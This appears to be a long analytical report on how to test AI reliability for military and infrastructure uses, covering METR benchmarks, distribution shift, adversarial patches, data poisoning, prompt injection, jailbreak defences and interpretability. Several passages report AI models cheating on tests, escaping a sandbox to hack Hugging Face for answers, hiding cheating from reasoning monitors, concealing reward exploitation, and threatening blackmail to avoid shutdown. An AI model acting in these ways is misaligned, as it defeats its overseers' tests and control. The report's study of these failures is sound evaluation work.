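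The zero-failure bound assumes independent trials, so a test that repeats a small set of tasks provides weaker evidence when runs of the same task tend to agree. Thirty runs on each of 100 tasks make 3,000 runs, but they may provide little more information than 100 trials. At the extreme, a deterministic classifier that labels one photograph correctly 3,000 times has passed only one independent trial. Testers should count different situations rather than runs, and choose them in proportion to how often they will arise in use.

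Few difficult tasks are available. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, scored about 12 hours, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

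In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents kept improving on tasks where software can check the answer, but were weaker on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks help METR track the most capable models, but measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require a large number of short tasks.

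### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

To measure what an average success rate leaves out, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The group used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

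Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, gave software tools a 20 per cent chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used the results to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency differs from accuracy. One measure of consistency gives each task a score of (2q − 1)², where q is the fraction of attempts in which the agent succeeds, and averages the scores over all tasks. If an agent attempts a task five times, five successes score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that always fails the same tasks can therefore be more consistent than one that succeeds more often but erratically. An operator may prefer the more consistent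 agent because the operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, predictability and robustness, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had already solved, even though the researchers set the randomness of their answers to zero where the developer allowed it. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

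The results for confidence were mixed. *Calibration*, how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, improved clearly in recent models. *Discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Operators need both, because an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of its tasks and claims 80 per cent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

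Newer models also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, likewise notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A tester can therefore see a hundred harmless failures and still know little about how bad the worst one could be.

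The Princeton results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, at least on these benchmarks. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular agent is safe to use. The group used only one software set-up per benchmark, relied on a language model to judge violations, and chose its own weights for the overall score. The samples are also small by the standards of safety engineering. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, which would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.3 per cent, even if the agent never failed and all the runs were independent. The 825 runs on GAIA would lower that limit to 0.36 per cent, still far above what SIL 3 allows for a function that acts on demand.

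### What more trials cannot settle

The calculations so far assume that testers draw their trials from the conditions of actual use. If they do not, more trials give a more precise estimate of reliability only under the test conditions. METR's researchers have listed ways in which their tasks differ from ordinary work, and *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, bases a critique on them. Software scores every task, agents neither cooperate nor compete with others, resources are rarely tight, and very few tasks heavily penalise a single mistake. In military operations and grid control, the opposite is often true in all four respects. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge all of their work than when software checks the result.

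Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. This is further evidence against applying benchmark results to other work, more than against the benchmark itself. The comparison concerns software research, so the gap could be larger or smaller for a warship or a substation. How performance changes in unfamiliar conditions is partly a technical question about distribution shift, but testers can at least record where their trials came from and limit any claim to the conditions those trials covered.

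Updates create a different problem, because trials of one version are direct evidence about that version only. Between November 2025 and April 2026, METR added four successive OpenAI models to its tracker, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.4. One of METR's evaluations involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least a week or two. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and used five tasks for its capability tests. This was a preliminary look at whether the model could speed up AI research, which METR did not present as a reliability test, but the ten days give an idea of the time available between versions.

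A railway that needs eight years of observations to test an AI system cannot repeat them for every release. It can keep using the version it tested, but it then gives up later improvements and perhaps security fixes. Or it can use the old record as a Bayesian prior for the new version and run a shorter test. The more similar the two versions are, the shorter the test can be, but similarity is hard to establish for a learned model.

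Test results are hardest to interpret when the system exploits the test. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to raise a score. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. METR cautions that the prompts in a test can also affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication, which makes this unflattering finding more credible.

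Other models also cheat on tests. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that at least one in six of leading models' successes on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating or attempted cheating in every leading model it tested. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

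Undetected cheating inflates the success count. If an agent passed 90 per cent of its tasks but cheated on one in six of those passes, its true success rate would be 75 per cent. Cheating could also do harm in service. An agent told to clear the alarms at a pumping station might switch them off without fixing the pumps.

Testers can look for cheating and rescore the runs, as METR does. They can do less about a system that recognises a test and behaves differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Repeating the laboratory test 3,000 times would not have exposed the software. Investigators found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to record what a system would do in real service while people still do the job. This gives the system fewer signs that it is being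 tested, but the railway would again collect its trials at only one obstacle a day.

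## How well does AI hold up in unfamiliar conditions and under attack?

A year of trials on one railway line is evidence of how an AI system performs on that line, with those cameras and in that year's weather. On another line, or in a harder winter, the system faces distribution shift, and the trial results may be poor predictors of its performance.

Shift does damage because training favours any cue that lowers the average error on the training examples, even if the cue has nothing to do with the object. Suppose a vehicle's shape indicates the right label in 90 per cent of photographs everywhere, while the background, like the gravel in the earlier example, indicates it in 98 per cent of the training set. Training will then favour the background. If the background is right only half the time in a new region, the classifier's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, although shape alone would still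 have given 90 per cent.

Many ordinary changes can make a classifier's cues less reliable. In an infrared picture, a tank's warm engine stands out against snow, but much less against desert rock at noon. A new camera alters the colours and the noise, and a steeper viewing angle hides wheels and gun barrels. Sometimes the right answer changes even though the pictures stay the same. If a militia starts moving ammunition in bread vans, a classifier that labels every bread van civilian will mislabel those vans.

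### Measured losses

Armed forces publish few figures on how well their AI holds up, and the best known come from officers' remarks. In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental Air Force program for recognising targets. Its developers had trained it on pictures from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. On pictures from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. The false confidence was arguably worse than the errors, because an operator who saw low confidence would at least have known to call an analyst.

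Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven, the Pentagon's main software for finding targets in imagery, was right about 60 per cent of the time, and about 30 per cent on a snowy day. The reporting does not say how many pictures were used or how testers chose them, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of these differences than of their size.

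*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for distribution shift, provides a better-controlled comparison. One test asks a model to sort satellite pictures into 62 kinds of building and land use, including military facilities. A model trained on older pictures and tested on newer ones was right 32.3 per cent of the time in the region where it did worst. A model of the same design trained on some of the newer pictures as well reached 48.6 per cent. A few years of new construction and a different mix of places had lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points, without any attempt to deceive the model.

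People can also create a shift on purpose, without knowing how the software works. In the best-known case, Marines evaded a sensor from DARPA's Squad X programme that was meant to warn infantry of people approaching. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, which relies on the recollection of Phil Root, a DARPA official. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the sensor to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach and touch it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

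The system had learned to detect people walking because its training data contained little else. If the attempts had been independent, eight successes in eight would put the true evasion rate above 69 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but some Marines shared a box, so their attempts were not independent. Six days of data from one squad is also very little, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023. Somersaults would probably not defeat a current detector. The trial is still good evidence that ordinary soldiers can find a gap in the training data within a day, so testers should let them try.

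Electricity demand also shifted sharply in 2020. Grid operators forecast demand every day so that generation can match it, and their models typically use the weather, the calendar and recent consumption. When governments closed offices and schools, weekday demand no longer followed its usual pattern. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, added data on how much people moved around. Each region had only a short record of the pandemic, so they trained one model across several regions of the United States and Europe. In their simulations, it outperformed conventional forecasting methods more than threefold.

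The older models lacked an input that nobody had needed before. Grid operators could at least see the problem quickly, because they can compare a forecast with actual demand within a day. They also keep spare generation for such errors. By contrast, if a drone mistakes a tank for a lorry and flies on, the error may never be corrected.

### What a small drone can run

Drones face unfamiliar conditions with less computing power than a laboratory has. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) reports that the best object detectors for small onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. This figure does not seem to measure how much performance a detector loses when it leaves the laboratory.

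Steckler links the passage to an earlier version of *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a review of a popular family of detectors. Engineers score detectors by *mean average precision* (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them. In the current version of the review, the smallest YOLO27 model, with 3 million parameters, scores 42.3, which is 30 per cent lower than the 60.4 scored by the largest, with 72 million. The review describes both scores as preliminary until others have checked them. Both models were tested on the same collection of everyday photographs, so the 30 per cent gap comes from using a smaller model and doesn't measure the effect of a change in weather or terrain.

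Moving one model onto lighter hardware usually reduces accuracy less. Engineers often compress a detector by storing its parameters as 8-bit whole numbers. *Optimization of Real-Time Object Detection on Edge Devices via Lightweight CNN Architectures* cites losses of 0.4 to 4.8 mAP points from this step, depending on the design. The loss is much greater on the smallest chips. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) gives results for microcontrollers, the simple processors found in appliances and cheap sensors. At their fastest settings, they took 0.1 to 0.66 seconds per image and scored only 7 to 17, on an easier test than the one above. At their most accurate, they scored 35 to 41 but took between 1.3 and nearly 13 seconds. In that time, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover between 26 and nearly 260 metres.

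This is a shortage of capability that shows up on an ordinary benchmark and that a better chip can reduce. Steckler notes that both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Nvidia's Jetson processors, which are far more powerful than microcontrollers. Other limits on drone perception have more to do with data. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars will operate, and nobody has a similar dataset for a battlefield. Uncrewed ships still detect whales and dolphins less well than sailors do because there are too few examples to train on. Navigation by camera works best at high altitude, where a drone can compare the ground with satellite pictures, but the cheap drones common in Ukraine fly low. More data can also introduce new faults. When researchers trained driverless cars on crash data, the cars swerved so aggressively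 that they caused more crashes.

### How deliberate attacks work

An attacker can search for a model's weak points with much the same mathematics that developers use to train it. During training, developers calculate how the model's error changes when each parameter changes slightly. An attacker who has a copy of an image model can calculate how its answer changes when each pixel changes slightly, and then alter all the pixels in the directions that make a wrong answer more likely.

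*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why changes too small to see can fool an image classifier. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every number by 0.004, about one step of brightness on an ordinary screen, and chooses each change to push the total the same way, the total moves by 150,528 × 0.004 × 0.01, or about 6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.016, so the attack has nearly 400 times the effect. Good results in rain or with a dirty lens are therefore weak evidence of how a model will do against an attacker. Attackers who don't have a copy of the model can often build a similar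 one and attack that, because pictures altered to fool one tend to fool the other.

An enemy can rarely change the pixels inside a drone's camera directly, so physical attacks alter the scene in front of it. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, described how a specially designed sticker, called an *adversarial patch*, can make a model overlook an object or mistake a tank for a school bus. A patch is plainly visible and covers only a small area, but the attacker can put any pattern in that area. The patch has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, which makes physical attacks harder than digital ones.

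Decoys can fool AI without any such calculation. Steckler writes that Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that mask body heat, and cites reports that China trains soldiers in "counter-AI warfare". A model that labels an inflatable tank as a tank has classified its shape correctly, and a person might well label it the same way.

#### Poisoned training data

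Attackers can also compromise a model by planting material in its training data. The aim is often to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionately more text. In each training set they hid documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish.

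About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size, though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training data. A hundred documents did not work reliably. Anyone who can publish a few hundred web pages could in principle carry out this attack. The result does not show that an attacker could plant a backdoor that does something more useful than produce gibberish, such as making a model miss one army's vehicles, or that the same number of documents would work on the much larger models now in use. DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee clean data for models trained on the internet.

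Random testing can also miss a backdoor, because the model can pass 3,000 trials, or 3 million, if none contains the trigger. Systems that keep learning in service face a related risk, because the fresh data that help them adapt to a new front may include examples the enemy planted.

#### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and nothing inside it reliably separates the two. Someone who can write part of the material can therefore insert a command, an attack called *indirect prompt injection*. An intelligence assistant reads captured documents and enemy social media posts, and a power company's assistant reads e-mails and suppliers' manuals, so outsiders write much of what both process.

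In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a prompt-injection flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. One e-mail could make the assistant send out internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. In December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, unlike the comparable flaw in databases, which programmers can remove by keeping commands and data apart. It advised designers to limit the damage that a manipulated model can do.

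*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In the contest, most of the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 tries.

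### Defences that failed

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, and many have failed soon after publication. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied largely on disrupting the calculation that attackers use to choose their changes to an image. The weak points remained, and attackers could still find them by estimating the calculation another way. The researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

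The same has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and against *jailbreaks*, in which users talk a model out of its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had generally used fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used *adaptive* attacks, which take account of the defence and improve with each attempt. These succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. In a separate contest, some 500 participants between them defeated every defence they faced.

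These attackers had more time and more attempts than an enemy might get against a guarded military network, where repeated probing could raise an alarm. Even so, the results are strong evidence that certifiers should not accept a defence just because it stopped earlier attacks. They should pay skilled people who know exactly how the defence works to try to break it. If those people fail, certifiers should treat the result as provisional, because it shows only that this group could not break the defence in the time they had.

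### What a certificate proves

A *certificate of robustness* is a mathematical proof that no change of a certain kind, up to a certain size, can alter the model's answer for a given input. It is meant to spare developers from having to counter each new attack within those limits.

The best-known method for large image classifiers comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and has the classifier label them all. The most common label wins. A slight alteration of the original picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower limit on the winning label's probability and p_B an upper limit on the runner-up's. No alteration smaller than R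 can then change the winner, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With σ = 0.5, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The certificate covers only small changes to a picture. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the picture's colour values, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which gives √3, or about 1.73, and already falls outside the certificate. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values and can change the picture by up to √7,500, or about 87. Certifying against that patch at the same probabilities would require a σ of about 37, and noise that strong would hide a picture whose values run only from 0 to 1.

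Even at σ = 0.5, the noise lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right 57 per cent of the time, against about 76 per cent for an ordinary network of the same type. Their classifier was both right and provably stable against changes up to a radius of 1 for only 37 per cent of the photographs.

The proof guarantees only that small changes to a picture won't change its label, so a wrong label can be certified too. Each proof covers one picture, and it holds with high confidence rather than certainty because the defender estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies. It doesn't cover a Marine under a box, because that is a different scene and not a small change to a picture of a person walking.

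#### Certificates against patches

Other methods assume that the attacker can make any change, but only within a patch of limited size. PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), covers different parts of the picture with a series of masks, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. When the answers under different masks disagree, the method adds a second mask to decide which to keep. If the classifier labels a clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks, no single patch of the permitted size can change the final answer.

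On ImageNet, PatchCleanser was right on 83.9 per cent of unattacked photographs, close to what the same network achieved without the defence. It could guarantee a correct answer for 62.1 per cent of them against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. The 50 by 50 patch above would fall outside this guarantee because it covers about 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 picture, and a patch on a tank seen from close by can fill even more of the view. The masks also require many extra runs of the model for each picture, and a small drone has little computing power to spare for them.

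A certifier can still use such a result, because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided they stay within the permitted size. Whether an enemy's attacks will stay within that size depends on camouflage and camera range, and cannot be proved mathematically.

### What DARPA's programmes found

DARPA has run two programmes on deliberate attack. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which began around 2020, aimed to build defences against altered sensor data and physical patches. Turek told CSIS that it had produced state-of-the-art defences, some of them with researchers at Google, and that DARPA had passed several tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. He gave no measurements of how well they work. GARD's public testing resources may prove more lasting. They include Armory, a platform for trying attacks against defences, and APRICOT, a collection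 of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. Better testing is useful because new defences so often fail.

Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) deals with systems in the field. It aims to build a model *red team*, a group that attacks its own side's equipment to find weaknesses. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* describes SABER's targets as autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for part of the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026).

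SABER's public material covers its aims and contracts but no results so far. DARPA justifies the programme by saying that researchers have mostly tested patches, poisoning and model theft in simulations or controlled physical settings. It says nobody has demonstrated these attacks under operational conditions, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, added in a DARPA announcement that there is no well-developed way to check deployed AI systems for such weaknesses.

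This supports part of the argument that missing assurance holds adoption back, since by DARPA's own account the evidence about attacks does not exist. It also weakens another part, because Bastian was speaking of systems that forces already use, so somebody approved them without that evidence. The danger is "largely unknown" and may be small, since an enemy with artillery and radio jammers may seldom need to design a sticker that fools an AI system.

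### People and older sensors are fooled too

Armies fooled each other with dummy tanks long before machine learning, and flares can divert heat-seeking missiles. People, like machines, make mistakes in fog, and they also make them when tired or rushed. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that some pictures altered to deceive neural networks also misled people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. If the alternative to a classifier is a tired analyst who is right 84 per cent of the time, a commander should ask which of them does better in the conditions at hand, and should not hold out for a machine that nobody can deceive. The machine may well do better in clear weather and when there is a great deal to classify.

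People and AI make different kinds of errors, however. A person with a moment to look is unlikely to mistake a tank with a sticker on it for a school bus, and a sentry will be suspicious of a cardboard box moving towards him even if his training never covered it. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared people and image networks picture by picture and found that they made mistakes on the same pictures little more often than chance would produce. This is a good reason to pair people with AI, since each can catch errors that the other misses, provided the person really looks.

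The same study found that networks of different designs tended to fail on the same pictures. Copies of a single model all fail on the same inputs. If two guards each miss one intruder in ten and their mistakes are independent, one intruder in 100 gets past both. If two cameras each miss one in ten but run the same model on nearly the same view, about one in ten still gets past both. A patch that hides a lorry from one drone hides it from every drone in the fleet with that model and a similar view, so the enemy needs to discover it only once.

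Older equipment shares this problem to some extent, because a flare that fools one missile fools others of the same type. But engineers could usually work out from the seeker's physics what would fool it, and design the next one to distinguish a flare from an engine. With a learned model, neither attacker nor defender can list the weak points in advance, and the same model may run in thousands of drones, or in many substations equipped by one supplier.

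One advantage of sharing a model is that a repair can reach every copy overnight, whereas an army has to teach each new recruit about decoys separately. But the repaired model is a new version that needs fresh tests. Buying from several suppliers helps less than it seems to if their models learned from similar data. In Zou and colleagues' contest, attacks that worked on one company's agent often worked on others. Using different kinds of sensors offers more protection, because paint that confuses a camera does not affect radar. However, Steckler points out that each added sensor needs carrying capacity, power and computing that a small, cheap drone does not have.

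## What can interpretability tell an operator or a certifier?

If engineers could see how a model reaches its answers, they might find some of its weak points before an enemy exploits them or a hard winter exposes them. Different decisions require different information about the model. If the track classifier recommends stopping a train, the dispatcher has perhaps half a minute to accept or refuse, and needs to know whether the alarm is likely to be false. If the classifier misses a fallen tree, an investigator will have months to find out why, and will want to know whether other trains with the same model are in danger. A certifier has to decide before the railway installs the system, and needs to know in which conditions it will fail.

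DARPA made a similar division in its four-year Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017. Turek's slides on the programme, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish three groups. Service members need explanations that help them decide, regulators need decisions they can defend, and developers need enough detail to repair the system.

In its guide to AI Forge, DARPA objects that many current methods support only correlational claims, such as "this feature mattered". It wants testable causal claims about which internal mechanism produces a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. In the earlier gravel example, the correlational claim is that pale gravel and the answer "military" tend to occur together. The causal claim is that the gravel produces the answer, so the classifier will label a tank on grass as civilian. A tester can check that claim by running the classifier on photos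 of tanks on grass.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a classifier's answer. The simplest kind uses the same pixel-by-pixel calculation as an adversarial attack. If the map highlighted the gravel instead of the tank, a reviewer would know that something was wrong.

A saliency map can look sensible without depending on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, tests for this by replacing a trained model's parameters with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. The maps should then look very different, because a model with random parameters has learned nothing. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were largely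 independent of the parameters. Such a method may only be tracing the edges of objects. It would outline a tank neatly whatever the classifier was responding to, and an operator would probably find the outline convincing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the check's results depend on the pictures used. Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the right label. The paper also noted that the correct map is generally unknown, which makes any method hard to grade.

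Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image influenced the classifier. A bright area over a tank could mean that the classifier responds to the tank's shape, its paint or a sticker on its side. Each would lead to different failures, so the map gives a certifier little basis for predicting them, though it helps an investigator decide where to look.

### Models that people can read

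Some models need no separate explanation, because a person can follow the whole calculation. A learning procedure might produce a short list of rules for a pump, such as "raise an alarm if the bearing is above 90°C and vibration has doubled within an hour". Engineers can read each rule, ask where the 90°C threshold came from, and test the rule at 89°C and 91°C. This restores much of the written chain of evidence that conventional software has and learned models usually lack.

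Short rules can be surprisingly accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues produced three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can draw on more than 100 items of information. But nobody can write a readable rule that recognises a tank from pixels, because a single pixel, unlike age, sex or previous offences, means almost nothing to a person.

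*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a partly interpretable image model, designed to map how much each small patch of a picture contributes to the answer. The maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised the model's parameters, so they do reflect what it has learned. But a reviewer still has to guess what about a patch mattered.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An operator can read these steps without special tools, and an investigator can review them in the logs. But the steps are an output of the model, and nothing guarantees that they describe the computation that produced the answer. Because they look like a person's account of a decision, it is tempting to treat them as evidence of how the model reached it.

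In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They asked models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note attributing it to a professor. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. An investigator relying on that reasoning would usually have missed the real reason for the answer. Both models are now old, and the rates may differ for current ones.

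Written reasoning can still expose misbehaviour. In 2025 OpenAI's researchers found that a monitor with access to a coding agent's reasoning caught much more cheating than one with access only to its actions. When they penalised the agent for reasoning that revealed cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

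If a model's recorded reasoning shows it planning to falsify a reading, that is good grounds for stopping the model. The absence of such a plan is much weaker grounds for approving it, especially if the developer has trained the model on how its reasoning looks.

### Reading the internal state

Researchers can also study a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, instead of the text. One tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers label each pattern, for example "bank details" or "French", by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

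The dictionaries are expensive to train, and their contents are less stable than a certifier would want. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that two dictionaries trained on the same data contain different patterns, and that a pattern that affects behaviour on one kind of text may not do so on another. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made work on dictionaries a lower priority in 2025 after poor results on practical tasks.

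An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how such patterns influence one another. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of patterns estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The graphs thus showed that the model's explanation was wrong, although its answer was right. But each graph covers only one prompt, and the researchers said they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

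#### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that needs less computation, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The researchers calculated how small changes in one layer's activations alter the final layer, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers for each layer, called a Jacobian. Multiplying the activations by this table and converting the result to vocabulary scores gives a ranked list of words, many of which the model never writes.

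The researchers also tested whether the patterns affect Claude's answers. They gave Claude a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared on the list although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research. This is the kind of causal result DARPA wants, although the question was very simple.

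They then tried the lens on two models that colleagues had trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit biases in the software that graded its answers, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words as the model began to answer ordinary questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. Those words never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent in the lens's lists for this model and almost absent from those for a normal model.

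These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose which words to count knowing what each model was hiding, which a certifier wouldn't know. Even if the two models were a random sample, detecting both would show only that the method catches more than about 22 per cent of such models, at 95 per cent confidence.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an e-mail assistant and learned from messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It did not blackmail the executive. However, the lens's lists included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, it threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Suppressing the patterns could also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the experiment does not show what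 it would do in a real office. Testers could still use this method to look for signs that a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a problem that thousands of repeated trials could miss.

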